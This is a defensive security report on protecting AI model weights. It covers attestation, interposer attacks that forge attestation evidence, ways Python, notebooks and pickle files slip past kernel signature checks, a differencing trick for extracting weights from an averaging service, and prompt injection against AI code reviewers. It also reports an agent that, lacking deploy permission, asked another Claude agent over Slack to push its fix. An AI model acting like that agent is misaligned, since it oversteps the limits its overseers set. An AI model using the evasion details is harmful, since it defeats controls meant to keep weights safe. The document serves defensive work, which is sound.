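1. The model's owner compiles the model in advance and encrypts the weights and GPU kernels. The owner also computes an authentication code over the kernels in their correct order. This works like a signature, except that the owner and the accelerator share one secret key.
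2. The host copies the encrypted model and the user's encrypted input to the accelerator, queues the tasks and asks it to start.
3. The accelerator cuts off the host's access to the model, the input and the task queue.
4. The accelerator checks that the tasks point to the right addresses and that the kernels there match the owner's sequence. If anything differs, it stops.
5. It decrypts the weights and input and runs the model.
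6. It encrypts the answer with the user's key and lets the host read only that.

In the identity-matrix example, the host could no longer feed its own input to a middle layer of the model, because the approved sequence runs from start to finish while the host is locked out. A separate rule stops the host from designating the weights' location as the place for results. The firmware also blocks debugging commands, which could otherwise read the memory directly.

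The overhead depends mostly on how much computing the model does:

| Measurement | Added time |
|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (125 million parameters), 50-token input | 16.03% |
| GPT-Neo, 100-token input | 13.74% |
| GPT-Neo, input of about 2,000 tokens | 0.91% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), input of about 2,000 tokens | 0.028% |
| Loading GPT-Neo | 50% to 71% |
| Loading Llama models | No measurable difference |

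GPT-Neo's percentages look bad mainly because the model is small. It normally loads in about a quarter of a second, so even a 71% increase is hard to notice.

These results are encouraging, but they come from one accelerator with 32 GB of memory, running models of up to 13 billion parameters and handling one request at a time. A leading model runs across many accelerators, which would also have to protect the data they exchange and coordinate the order of operations. The security analysis is informal and excludes side channels, such as information leaked through timing or power use. An AI developer also couldn't install a similar design on NVIDIA's accelerators without NVIDIA's help, because those accelerators accept only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

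### Cheap physical attacks on memory and attestation keys

Three attacks published in 2025 targeted the host processors that NVIDIA's protection relies on. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) puts the cost of the first two, Battering RAM and WireTap, at $50 to $1,000. Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure* notes that WireTap mainly showed how cheap a known kind of attack had become.

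The third, TEE.fail, also works on the newer DDR5 memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built the equipment for it from second-hand parts, whereas earlier research had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

| Attack | Memory type | Equipment cost | Access needed | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Physical access to the server | The provisioning key behind attestation for SGX, an Intel protection feature, and a way around AMD's attestation |
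| WireTap | DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | Physical access to the server | Data from a program that SGX was protecting |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Physical access and a modified operating system kernel | Intel's provisioning key for SGX and TDX, and signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |

TEE.fail exploits a tradeoff in how these processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value, so someone who watches the memory traffic can learn to recognize secret values without breaking the encryption. Intel's earlier design for personal computers avoided this weakness but could protect only 512 MB of memory, while the server design can protect up to 1 TB.

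Intel's provisioning key let Chuang and colleagues sign false evidence that any software was running in a protected environment. They then presented a genuine NVIDIA accelerator's attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them run AI programs with no protection without having to extract a key from an accelerator. The researchers didn't steal a model's weights this way. But a key service that trusted the same evidence would presumably send its key to the attacker, who could then decrypt the weights without accessing the accelerator's memory.

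In response to *TEE.fail* (Chuang et al., 2025), Intel said the attack doesn't change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. The paper reports that AMD takes the same view and that Intel has ruled out fixing current chips through a processor update.

NVIDIA's white paper, published two months before TEE.fail, is harder to reconcile with the attack's results. It listed preventing leaks through interposers on DDR memory as a goal and excluded only "sophisticated physical attacks". TEE.fail took expertise to develop, but hobbyists can build the device for under $1,000, so it is hard to call the attack sophisticated.

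### When someone else runs the data centre

Because of these attacks, a key service shouldn't accept evidence from every genuine processor. An attacker could buy one server, extract its key at home and use it to forge evidence. Chuang and colleagues recommend verifying that a server is in a secure location, or accepting only individual processors known to be in one. An attacker would then need to reach a machine in a secure location.

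This works well if the developer guards the building, but if an untrusted company runs it, that company's staff can reach every machine on the list. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, so occasional inspections would offer little protection. The same problem affects OPAQUE's manifest for protecting weights on customers' machines.

Attestation still has some value in such a data centre. It can stop a remote administrator, another customer on the same hardware or malware on the host, because none of these can install an interposer. An operator who wants the weights has to send someone to tamper with a server, which is riskier than copying a file and may leave evidence. That may be enough protection for a model of modest value. For weights that a state would spend millions to steal, the developer would be relying on the operator's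 honesty and physical security, much as it would without attestation.

Better hardware could change this. Thiergart and colleagues call for tamper protection around the accelerator's computing cores and memory, where the weights are unencrypted during use. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security measures and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Such a module would also need to protect its attestation key from someone with physical access to the device and plenty of time.

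## Why approving Python or a notebook approves almost anything

Suppose a developer adds Python to the allowlist of a machine that holds model weights, because the model-serving software needs it. An intruder with stolen credentials logs in and runs "python copy.py". The Linux kernel checks the signature on the Python program, which is valid, and starts it. Python then opens copy.py, which is unsigned, and carries out its instructions. The kernel doesn't check copy.py for a signature, because Python only reads the file, as programs routinely do with text files.

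The result is different if someone runs the script directly. Red Hat's *bash script fails with 'Permission denied' error due to IMA policy* describes a machine that requires signatures on programs. The command "./sleep.sh" fails on that machine, even though the file has execute permission, because the kernel treats the script as a program. The command "sh sleep.sh" would instead start the signed shell, which would read the script as data. Salaün (2024), a Microsoft engineer working to close this gap, describes it as "./script.sh vs. sh script.sh".

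Code can reach Python in several other ways. One is a notebook, a document in a web browser where a researcher types code into cells, runs each cell separately and sees the result below it.

| How the code arrives | What the kernel handles | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Started directly, as "./analysis.py" | A request to execute the script | The script and Python |
| Named in a command, as "python analysis.py" | The start of Python, then an ordinary file read | Python only |
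| Written into the command itself, after "python -c" | The start of Python with some extra text | Python only |
| Imported by another script | An ordinary file read | Nothing new |
| Typed into a notebook cell | Data arriving at a Python process that is already running | Nothing new |
| Sent by another computer | Data arriving at a Python process that is already running | Nothing new |

The kernel therefore treats a notebook server the same as any program that runs whatever text it receives over a network, which is what a notebook server does once the user enters a password.

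IMA has the same gap. Its rule for executed files leaves out scripts that another program opens, according to the openEuler Linux documentation, *Kernel Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA)*. An administrator can write a broader rule covering every file a given account reads, but that would include datasets, logs and temporary files, which nobody can sign in advance. A rule that accepts stored hashes instead of signatures would probably accept the intruder's script too.

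### Plug-ins, configuration and other inputs that act as code

Plug-ins extend a program with code that it loads while running. If a plug-in is a compiled library, the kernel can check it, because the program must request executable memory to load it. IPE, for example, applies its rules to such requests, according to the Linux kernel documentation. Loading a plug-in written in Python produces only a file read.

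Configuration files can also act as code. A training program might let researchers choose a function by name, with a line such as "loss: mylab.losses.weighted". The program imports whatever the line names and calls it. Python's standard library includes functions that delete files, open network connections and run shell commands, so someone who can edit this line may be able to do these things without adding any code. A safer program accepts only names on a short list of permitted functions.

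### Model files that run code when they load

Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, applies the same idea to model files. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can import a function by name and call it with chosen arguments. A legitimate model file uses this to rebuild its arrays of numbers, but a malicious one can run a shell command while the file is loading, before anyone has used the model. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings of public pickle models that stole credentials or gave an attacker remote control of the computer.

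The pickle format is becoming less common in new models but is still heavily used. *DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%), and the most popular file had 7.2 million monthly downloads. Older repositories add a great deal to that use. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites an estimate that downloads of repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million a month to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025.

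Those download figures somewhat overstate the danger. *PickleBall* (2025) reports 1.70 billion monthly downloads for repositories that held both a pickle file and a copy in a safer format, and the count doesn't show which copy people loaded.

Some repositories also come with ordinary Python files. A new model design may need code that the standard libraries don't have, so the model's creator publishes it with the weights. DeepSeek-R1's repository, for example, contains a Python file that defines the model's configuration. If a user loads the model with the option "trust_remote_code", the library downloads the repository's code and runs it with all the permissions of the user's program. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. All 42 repositories they examined on two smaller platforms depended on custom code.

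Scanning the model file doesn't help with the Python code that runs during loading. Siddiq and colleagues ran four tools that Hugging Face uses to check uploads, and none reported anything in this code. The tools mainly examine the model files.

Pickle is a risk even if an AI developer never loads an outsider's model on the machines that hold its own weights. Training jobs regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model. If these are pickle files, anyone who can write to the checkpoint storage can run code on the next machine that loads one. That code would run inside an approved program, after the machine had passed attestation and received its keys, so permission to write checkpoints would be as sensitive as permission to deploy software.

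### Linux's execution check for interpreters

Linux 6.14, released in 2025, lets an interpreter check whether the kernel would allow a script before running it. The interpreter opens the file and calls `execveat` with the `AT_EXECVE_CHECK` flag. The kernel applies the checks it would apply if the file were run directly, including any IMA or IPE rules, and returns the result without running anything. The interpreter then has to enforce that result. It should pass `execveat` the open file rather than the file's name, so that nobody can swap in a different file between the check and the read.

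Administrators control what happens next with two settings. SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE tells interpreters to refuse files that fail the check. SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE tells them to refuse typed commands and code written into the command line. The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* (2024) page gives a use for each combination:

| Refuse unapproved files | Refuse interactive code | Intended use |
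|---|---|---|
| No | No | The default, which still lets administrators log what a stricter setting would have blocked |
| Yes | No | Sessions of trusted users who might run a malicious file by accident |
| No | Yes | Services whose scripts another mechanism already verifies |
| Yes | Yes | Services that should run only trusted scripts |

A machine that holds model weights needs both settings, and the administrator should lock them so that a program can't turn them off. A notebook can't work with both on, because blocking interactive code also blocks the notebook's cells.

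The check works only in interpreters that perform it, and very few do. In a thread on Python's discussion forum, *Adding support for Linux IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture)*, a developer proposed adding it to standard Python. The reply was that this isn't "on the table currently", partly because users would expect complete protection and the project lacks the staff to promise it. Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, lists the equivalent feature for Linux as not yet implemented.

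openEuler's version of the Bash shell is the clearest example of an interpreter in use that does make the check. When the administrator has turned on a boot setting, the patch, wangyuhang (2024), *only scripts verified by execveat are allowed to run*, checks the script file that Bash is about to run. It adds no check for commands typed or written into the command line.

Other parts of Linux are further along. A patch by Huang (2025), also at Microsoft, lets IPE apply its rules when an interpreter checks with the kernel whether a script may run, and has been in the kernel since December 2025. The most common C library, glibc, now defines the flag, as Nagy (2026) noted in June. Soss (2026) was still proposing the necessary function for musl, a smaller alternative. An AI developer that wants the protection in Python today has to maintain its own modified version.

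Even with a cooperating interpreter, someone can change a script after it is checked but before the interpreter reads it. *Add O_DENY_WRITE* (Salaün, 2025) proposed a way for interpreters to block such changes. Kernel maintainer Christian Brauner rejected it, arguing that the work belonged in the interpreters and that making files unwritable would break other software. Developer Aleksa Sarai pointed out that people who need this level of security would probably keep their scripts on storage protected by dm-verity or fs-verity, where nobody can change them. Such changes are therefore easy to prevent on a machine that holds weights and has a read-only system image.

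The check also can't cover code that an approved script creates while running. Python's "eval" function runs any text as code, so an approved script that calls it on a user's input is itself an interpreter.

### Audit hooks and script rules on Windows

Python's audit hooks are another way to control what Python runs. A hook is a function that Python calls before certain events, such as opening a file, importing a module, turning text into code or looking up a function named in a pickle file. The hook can log the event or stop it by raising an error. Unlike the kernel, it can catch a notebook cell or a string passed to "eval".

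A developer has to build the hook into its own version of Python so that the hook is active before any script starts. The hook could then run the Linux execution check on every code file. l0kod's *Script execution control on Linux* links to a proof of concept for Python, but it is some way from a maintained product.

It is difficult to decide what the hook should refuse. Parts of Python's standard library generate small pieces of code as text and then run them. PyTorch's compiler does this on a much larger scale, so a hook that blocked all generated code would stop most AI software. Allowing generated code only from approved libraries is more practical, but an attacker might cause one of those libraries to generate something harmful. Compiled extensions are another weakness because they can change Python's memory, including the hook's data, without triggering an event. The developer would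 have to remove any extension that gives scripts direct access to memory.

Windows has had such rules for longer. When a Windows code policy is active, PowerShell, Microsoft's command shell, runs approved scripts normally and limits other code to a restricted form of the language. The Node.js documentation describes two Windows policy settings, one that makes Node.js require approved code and one that turns off interactive use. Here too, the interpreter has to check with the operating system and enforce the result. Most AI training and serving happens on Linux, so these rules are more useful as a model for Linux than as protection for weights.

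### Weight formats without instructions

For model files, the simplest fix is a format that contains no instructions. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists each array's name, data type, shape and position, and the rest of the file is the arrays themselves. The loader copies the arrays into memory and never calls a function named in the file. A bug in the loader could still let an attacker in, but the loader is small enough for a developer to review thoroughly.

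Converting an old pickle file to safetensors normally means loading it once, which runs any code it contains. A developer should do this on a temporary machine with no valuable weights or passwords. The developer should then delete the original, since *PickleBall* found that people often keep the pickle file beside the new one for older software. Safetensors also can't replace custom model code, which needs the same review as any other program.

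If a team can't give up pickle yet, it can use a restricted loader or a scanner. A restricted loader permits only a list of known functions, and PyTorch has used one by default since version 2.6. But restricted loaders also reject some harmless models. According to Qin and colleagues, the loader that *PickleBall* describes failed on 51 of 252 harmless models, including 36 of 51 from YOLO, a popular family of object detectors. After enough failures, users may turn the restriction off.

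A scanner examines a file before someone loads it and reports anything suspicious. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models in Qin and colleagues' tests, including all 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe". PickleScan and two other scanners also couldn't read any of the test files that used known tricks to hide their pickle data. Qin and colleagues' own scanner caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged only 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. But they assembled this test set themselves, so the result shows little about attacks that nobody has invented yet. For weights worth stealing, a file format that can't run code is a better choice than a scanner.

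### Signing the interpreter, libraries and script together

A developer can avoid most of these problems by treating Python and one script as a single program. The build system puts the interpreter, the exact libraries and the reviewed script into one signed read-only image, whose root hash identifies the script as well as Python. This requires no changes to the kernel or Python.

Packaging a script with Python works only if nobody can use the packaged Python for anything else. If the image contains an ordinary "python" command, an intruder can use it to run a different script. The developer can instead build the interpreter into a small launcher that always runs the packaged script and has no interactive mode. The launcher must also ignore environment variables, since these settings can make Python load modules from another directory. The script's remaining options need review too, as do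 the flags of a job on Borg.

The package doesn't protect against a script that accepts code as input. If the packaged script loads pickle checkpoints or imports functions named in a configuration file, the signature covers the script but not the code those files cause it to run.

### The same ten lines as a cell, a script and a package

Suppose a researcher writes ten lines of Python that open a model's weights, calculate the average size of the numbers in each of its 100 layers and save the 100 results, which take up 800 bytes at 8 bytes each. Changing only the last line could make the code save the weights instead.

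| Form | What a reviewer can establish | What the kernel can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook cell | The text of the cell, if the notebook server logs it, usually after it has run | A signed Python process read the weights and wrote a file |
| Loose script | The text in the repository, but not whether the same text ran | Signed Python started, then read a text file and the weights |
| Loose script, with the execution check in Python | The text in the repository, and that the file had an approved signature when Python asked | The script file's signature was valid |
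| Signed package | The script, the library versions and the fixed options, all before the first run | The hash of the whole package |

The notebook is even harder to review than the table suggests, because what a cell does depends on the cells that ran before it. If an earlier cell redefined "mean" to return all of a layer's numbers instead of their average, these ten lines would save the full weights while looking harmless. The saved notebook may not show this, since a user can run cells in any order and then edit or delete them. A reviewer would need a log of every cell in the order it ran.

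With the loose script, the reviewer at least has a fixed text to read. However, the researcher can change the copy on the machine after the review, and the kernel will still start Python. The execution check would catch the change if the signature covers the reviewed text and Python also checks every module the script imports.

The key service can make a useful decision only for the package. It can release the weights' key to a program with the package's exact hash and refuse a version that saves the weights. For the notebook and the loose script, the service could at best confirm that the request came from an approved Python, and the intruder's program would pass the same check.

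### Leaving interpreters and shells off the machine

The strictest option is to have no interpreter on any machine that holds model weights. This is most practical for serving a finished model, because the program repeats the same operations for every request. The open-source program llama.cpp, written in C++, already runs many models without Python. A developer of a leading model would need its own compiled server and precompiled GPU kernels, and would have to update both whenever the model's design changed.

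Removing the "python" and "bash" commands isn't enough, because other programs contain interpreters. The debugger GDB includes Python, for example, and some text editors and monitoring tools can run scripts. Removing the shell also breaks programs that use it to start their helpers, until someone rewrites those programs.

Debugging becomes much slower without a shell. Suppose an engineer needs to try 15 commands to find out why a server is running out of memory. With a shell, at a minute per command, this takes 15 minutes. If each command must be replaced by a reviewed and signed diagnostic program that takes 30 minutes to prepare, the same search takes seven and a half hours.

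A developer can avoid much of this delay by including a diagnostic program that reports a fixed set of facts, such as how much memory each process is using or what it is doing. The engineer chooses from a list and can't enter free text. This works well for familiar faults, but the worst outages tend to come from faults that nobody anticipated.

Crash dumps also expose the weights, because a dump is a copy of a program's memory at the moment it failed, and a weight-serving program has the weights in memory. An engineer therefore can't study the dump on an ordinary computer. The server could instead save only the list of functions that were running, which is often enough to find the faulty code but doesn't show the data that caused the failure.

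On a test machine, the engineer can use a model of the same size with random weights, which should reproduce many memory and speed problems. It won't reproduce a fault that depends on the real weights, such as a number in one layer growing too large for its format. To investigate that kind of fault, the engineer has to add a specific measurement to the serving program, get the change reviewed and wait for the next release.

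## How researchers can change code quickly under these rules

A team running a finished product can wait for the next release, but machine-learning research consists largely of changing code. A researcher might start an experiment, see the model get worse, change two lines and start again, perhaps 20 times in a day. If a colleague had to approve every version first, the researcher would spend most of the day waiting while the colleague reviewed code that would soon be discarded.

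Google says in its account of Binary Authorization for Borg that human review before deployment doesn't suit "iterative development of machine learning code" or high-frequency data analysis. For this work, the company uses "alternative controls that compensate for human review", but it doesn't specify them.

### What Google has published about its exception

Lees and Chuvakin don't mention the exception in their later account of the same system. Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, don't name the alternative controls either, but they explain why the usual rules suit training poorly. Training often consists of improvised steps that nobody records in one place, and it may run across several systems instead of a single build service. Restarting a long run is expensive, so many training libraries let engineers "sideload" new code or data into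 a run already under way. A check at job start, like Borg's, would miss code added this way.

Chaudhuri and colleagues also describe a possible remedy, an "execution sandbox". Each job comes with a manifest that lists its permitted inputs and outputs. The sandbox blocks access to anything else and records every read and write. A researcher could then change the code freely as long as the manifest stayed the same. They present this as an ideal that a company would have to make compulsory for all such work, and they note that accelerators make training hard to sandbox. Even inside the sandbox, code can copy the weights into a results folder without breaking any rule if the manifest lists the weights as an input and the folder as an output.

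Google also automatically checks whether company policy allows data to be used in a training job. These checks run when somebody configures the job, before it starts, according to *Our Approach to Protecting AI Training Data* by Novak, Deutscher and colleagues. It's unclear whether Google counts any of this among its alternative controls, so outsiders can't judge whether the exception protects weights as well as review would.

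### Four ways to reduce the waiting

A developer that has to design its own controls can choose among at least four arrangements, or combine them:

| Arrangement | What unreviewed code can reach | Delay | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop on a small or less sensitive model, then review the code before it runs on the protected one | Only the less sensitive model | None until the final version, then one review | The reviewer misses something harmful, or the small model hides a fault |
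| Send requests to a restricted service that reads the weights | Only the service's answers | Seconds, or days if the service lacks the operation | Many small answers add up to a copy of the weights |
| Sign every program automatically and keep a record | The weights | Seconds or minutes | A thief finishes before anyone reads the record |
| Confine the program and cap its outbound data | The weights, inside the confined machine | Almost none | Slow theft, or a flaw in the confinement |

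The first arrangement catches most ordinary mistakes, since a misspelled variable name crashes the code on a small model just as it would on a large one. If only the last of the researcher's 20 versions runs on the protected model, the other 19 never need a reviewer. Google does something similar when it lets development jobs without sensitive data run with fewer controls. The arrangement works less well for faults that appear only at full size, such as running out of memory.

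With a restricted service, the researcher's notebook can't read the weights directly. The researcher might request the average size of the weights in layer 12, and a reviewed program would read the layer and return one number. The service must limit which requests it accepts. If it returned the average of any set of weights, a user could request the average of 1,000 weights and then the average of the same set without one of them. Multiplying each average by the number of weights it covers and subtracting would give the missing weight. At 1,000 weights a second, copying a trillion-weight model this way would take 32 years. If the service had an operation that returned a million weights per request, copying the model would take 17 minutes at 1,000 requests a second. It's safer to offer averages only over fixed sets, such as whole layers, and to cap the total amount of data each user receives.

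Automatic signing is the fastest option to adopt and gives the weights the least protection. The build system signs whatever the researcher submits, so the signature identifies the source code but doesn't imply that anyone approved it. Google's most permissive policy short of turning the check off is nearly equivalent, since it requires only traceable source code. The record may deter an employee who expects an investigation, but it is less likely to deter an intruder using that employee's password, who could copy the weights within minutes. Automatic signing is better suited to code that can't reach protected weights.

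Confinement limits what data can leave, on the assumption that the code may be harmful. At 1 megabit per second, a terabyte of weights would take 93 days to copy out, or 23 days if a thief first compressed them to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's limits on outbound data were still preliminary that May, and it expected to lower them until stealing weights before detection became very difficult. A cap on outbound data doesn't stop unreviewed code from altering the weights, so the code should have read-only access to them.

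### The draft SL5 Standard's split between two networks

Thiergart and colleagues combine several of these arrangements but keep them strictly separate. Their SL5 Network has no connection to the outside world. It contains the Weight Enclaves, where only tested and signed code may run and "interactive coding environments are prohibited". These rules cover training, fine-tuning and serving a protected model, because all three read its weights directly. They also cover mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour, for the same reason.

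In the wider network, developers can prototype rapidly with code that hasn't been through full human review. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind automated AI research, in which a protected model writes and runs experiments. The model stays in its enclave while its experiments run outside, in confined physical or virtual machines with few privileges. Unconfined software in the wider network should still follow the allowlist principle, though developers may balance this against speed.

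Suppose a protected model proposes a new training method. The method's code can run immediately on a small model in a confined machine. If the method works and the team wants to use it on the protected model, the code has to go through testing and signing like any other program.

In *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, Grzelak, Olive and Pande also call for strict confinement of model-written code. They consider filtering a model's output a useful extra layer but rely mainly on the limits the confined environment imposes.

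Traffic between the two networks passes through hardware that caps the data leaving each enclave. Programs outside can still send requests to approved services inside, so the restricted-service arrangement remains available. Thiergart and colleagues haven't set a number for the cap. They assume that the weights are much larger than the results that need to leave, and they call for other controls where this isn't true. To reduce the data sent, they suggest removing a model's reasoning from its answers or combining results. A protected model could also send out only a high-level plan, which a less capable model in the wider network would turn into code. The less capable model might implement the plan badly, and researchers would then lose some of the speed that the split is meant to preserve.

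### Interpretability, fine-tuning and a failed training run

The split probably hurts interpretability research most. Suppose a researcher wants to know which of a model's internal values change when it reads insecure code. The model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 values per token, and each value takes 2 bytes. That makes 2 megabytes per token and 2 terabytes for a million tokens, more than the weights in the earlier examples. At 1 megabit per second, the values for a single token would take 16 seconds to leave the enclave, and the full set would take half a year.

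The analysis therefore has to run inside, where the researcher can't type code. A signed tool could record values from any layer, apply a fixed set of calculations, and return only the summaries. This would be enough for questions that someone anticipated. But interpretability researchers often don't know what to calculate until they have looked at the data, and each new calculation would need another review. They can explore smaller models freely in the wider network, although what they find there may not hold for the large one.

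Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, is an easier case because the code often stays the same while the data and a few settings change. A developer can sign one fine-tuning program that accepts a dataset and a limited range of settings, and researchers can run it 30 times without a new code review. If researchers change the loss function, the formula that scores the model's mistakes during training, reviewers need to read the new one.

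The data needs its own checks. Novak and colleagues observe that fine-tuning involves more researchers and more varied datasets than initial training. Under the SL5 draft, outside data stays in a separate staging area until an automatic system has screened it, and people examine anything it flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening isn't good enough against sophisticated attackers.

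Delays in changing code cost the most when a training run fails. Suppose a run on 10,000 accelerators breaks down at 3 a.m. because a number in the model has grown too large. At $2 an hour per accelerator, each idle hour costs $20,000. The signed training program can offer the usual remedies without new code, such as returning to the last checkpoint, skipping a batch of data or lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights. If none of these works, an engineer has to write a fix, try it on a small model outside the secure environment, and get it reviewed and signed.

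If this takes three hours, the company loses $60,000. An engineer typing commands directly might have found the fault in 30 minutes, at a cost of $10,000. Over 50 such failures, the rule would add about five days and $2.5 million, or roughly 3% of the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4. A company in a close race might mind the delay more than the money. It could reduce the delay by keeping a reviewer on call. This is safer than letting engineers sideload unsigned code or use an emergency bypass, because an intruder might cause a crash to get the same privilege.

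### How much review the split requires

Suppose researchers start 4,000 jobs a day and each takes five minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take about 333 hours a day, which would require 67 people if each can review for five hours. If only 5% of the jobs need direct access to protected weights, that leaves 200 to review. Those take about 17 hours, which four people can manage.

The saving depends heavily on the assumptions. Five minutes may be enough to review a changed line but not a new program. At 30 minutes each, the 200 jobs take 100 hours and need 20 people. But many jobs repeat approved code with a different dataset or setting. If three quarters do, only 50 need a new review, which takes 25 hours at 30 minutes each. The 5% is also an average, so an interpretability team might need direct access for most of its jobs while other teams need none.

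Reviewers also have to be available when researchers need them. A five-minute review that waits two hours in a queue delays the researcher by two hours and five minutes, so the developer needs more reviewers than it would take just to cover the total daily review work.

### Code that AI models write

The load is growing because AI models now write most of the new code at some leading developers. At Google, the share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025, and had reached 75% when The Decoder published *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Human developers review that code. At Anthropic, Nolan (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, who leads the company's coding product, put the share at "pretty much 100%". *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by the company's deputy security chief, Clinton, gives about 80% of merged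 code. The most recent figure, from a securities filing that Infobae covered in October, is over 90% for September 2026. These numbers probably differ partly because people count different things.

Meta's published numbers are targets rather than results. According to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, the company wanted 65% of the engineers in some teams to use AI for more than three quarters of their code in the first half of 2026.

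Clinton reports that Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If the number of jobs that need protected weights grew by the same factor, the 17 hours of daily review would become 133 hours, enough work for 27 people. A developer would then be tempted to let AI do the review as well.

Anthropic has moved in that direction. In May 2025 it used Claude to help people review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, and to recheck small updates to changes that someone had already approved. It also required extra reviews for some changes in its most sensitive repositories. In Clinton's later account, Claude has a much larger role. Several review agents, each with a narrow task, examine every proposed change. A person must still approve every change to some codebases. Elsewhere, Claude can approve changes, and people check a sample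 of its approvals, weighted toward riskier changes. The company logs the reasons for each approval.

### How well reviewers find planted flaws

A reviewer who protects weights has to notice code deliberately made to look harmless, but the public figures on AI review mostly concern ordinary bugs. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's tool finds something in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines and 31% of those under 50 lines. Engineers mark fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. That low rate is good evidence that the findings are usually right, but it doesn't show how many flaws the tool misses, because engineers only judge what the tool reports.

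Clinton comes closer to giving a detection rate, reporting Anthropic's estimate that its current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. Those bugs had all passed review at the time, so they were presumably harder to spot than most. They were also accidental, whereas an attacker would try to hide a flaw.

Anthropic's security team tests new AI reviewers by trying to insert malicious changes. At first, a new reviewer can only post comments for a person to approve. Clinton doesn't report how often AI or human reviewers miss malicious changes, though he points out that software with security bugs ships regularly despite human review.

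A developer could measure both by planting harmful changes among ordinary ones. The test would have to be fairly large, because if a reviewer misses 10 of 100 planted flaws, the true miss rate for flaws of that kind could plausibly be from 5% to 18%. Flaws inserted by a state agency might also be harder to find than the ones in the test.

### Whether an AI review counts as the second review

One argument for counting an AI review is that human review is weaker than it appears under the rule. A person who has to approve 50 changes in a day may skim the last 20, while an AI reviewer can read every line of all 50. Clinton argues that agents with separate, narrow tasks "do not share biases and blindspots", and that if one makes a mistake or is compromised, another can catch the problem. An AI reviewer also has no password for an intruder to steal. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker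 used two stolen tokens to satisfy a two-person rule. A compulsory AI review would have been a separate obstacle, unless the attacker had used the owner's rights to turn it off.

Clinton's claim about blind spots is probably too strong if the agents run on the same model, because they can fail together, as builders that share a compiler can. If two reviewers each miss 10% of planted flaws, the share that both miss could be anywhere from 1%, if their mistakes are independent, to 10%, if they always miss the same ones. Only a test with planted flaws can show the real figure. A model may also overlook in review the flaws it overlooked while writing the code. An attacker with access to the same model can privately try versions of a change on it until one passes, which is much harder to do with a particular engineer.

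Code can also contain text meant for the reviewer, such as a comment that misdescribes what the next lines do. Thiergart and colleagues list inputs designed to compromise AI code review among the threats to an SL5 system. Grzelak and colleagues similarly warn that when one model judges another's output, hostile text can pass through the first model to the judge. A misleading comment can fool a person too, but a person is unlikely to obey an instruction hidden in the code.

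Separate agents can cooperate without anyone having planned it, so an agent that writes code could end up working with the agent meant to review it. Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that could investigate faults but had no permission to deploy a fix. After a model upgrade, it contacted another Claude agent over Slack and asked it to push the fix. The first agent seems to have been trying to do its job, and a human review stopped the change.

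Anthropic gives its customers stricter advice than it follows for some of its own code. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* recommends that a person make the decision, informed by the AI's findings. It warns that GitHub can count a bot's approval toward the required number, so a rule requiring two approvals may be met with only one from a person. It advises customers to name human owners for every part of the code, require their approval and keep the owners' credentials away from AI agents.

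In the setup Anthropic describes, the reviewing model's instructions, including a list of what to ignore, are in a file in the same repository as the code it reviews. Anyone who can change that file can weaken every later review, so the file needs a human owner too, as does any code on the ignore list.

AI authorship also makes it harder to tell how many people were involved in a change. Suppose an engineer asks Claude to write a change and then approves it. The system may record Claude as the author and the engineer as the independent reviewer, although only one person was involved. An intruder with that engineer's account could request and approve a harmful change alone. For code that can read protected weights, the developer should treat whoever requested the change as its author and require approval from a different person, with the AI review as an additional check.

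## What an intruder can and cannot do on a protected machine

Getting a harmful change through code review can take weeks, so an intruder with a researcher's stolen password may try to work on a server directly. What the intruder can do there depends on which of the earlier controls the server has.

Suppose a developer has three servers that run the same model. The first doesn't restrict which programs can run, and it stores the weights as unencrypted files on its disk. The second also stores the weights unencrypted, but it starts only programs on an allowlist, which includes a shell, Python and the usual administration tools. The third runs a signed read-only image without a shell or a general-purpose interpreter. Its weights are encrypted, and the key service sends the decryption key only to the weight-serving program on a server that has passed attestation.

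| Stage | No software control | Allowlist only | Signed image, kernel enforcement and attestation-gated key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the stolen password | It works | It works, because the allowlist checks programs and not people | It works for sending requests to approved services or submitting jobs, which then face the policy check |
| Arriving on the server | The intruder logs in and gets a shell | The same | There is no shell, so the intruder needs a flaw in a program that accepts network traffic |
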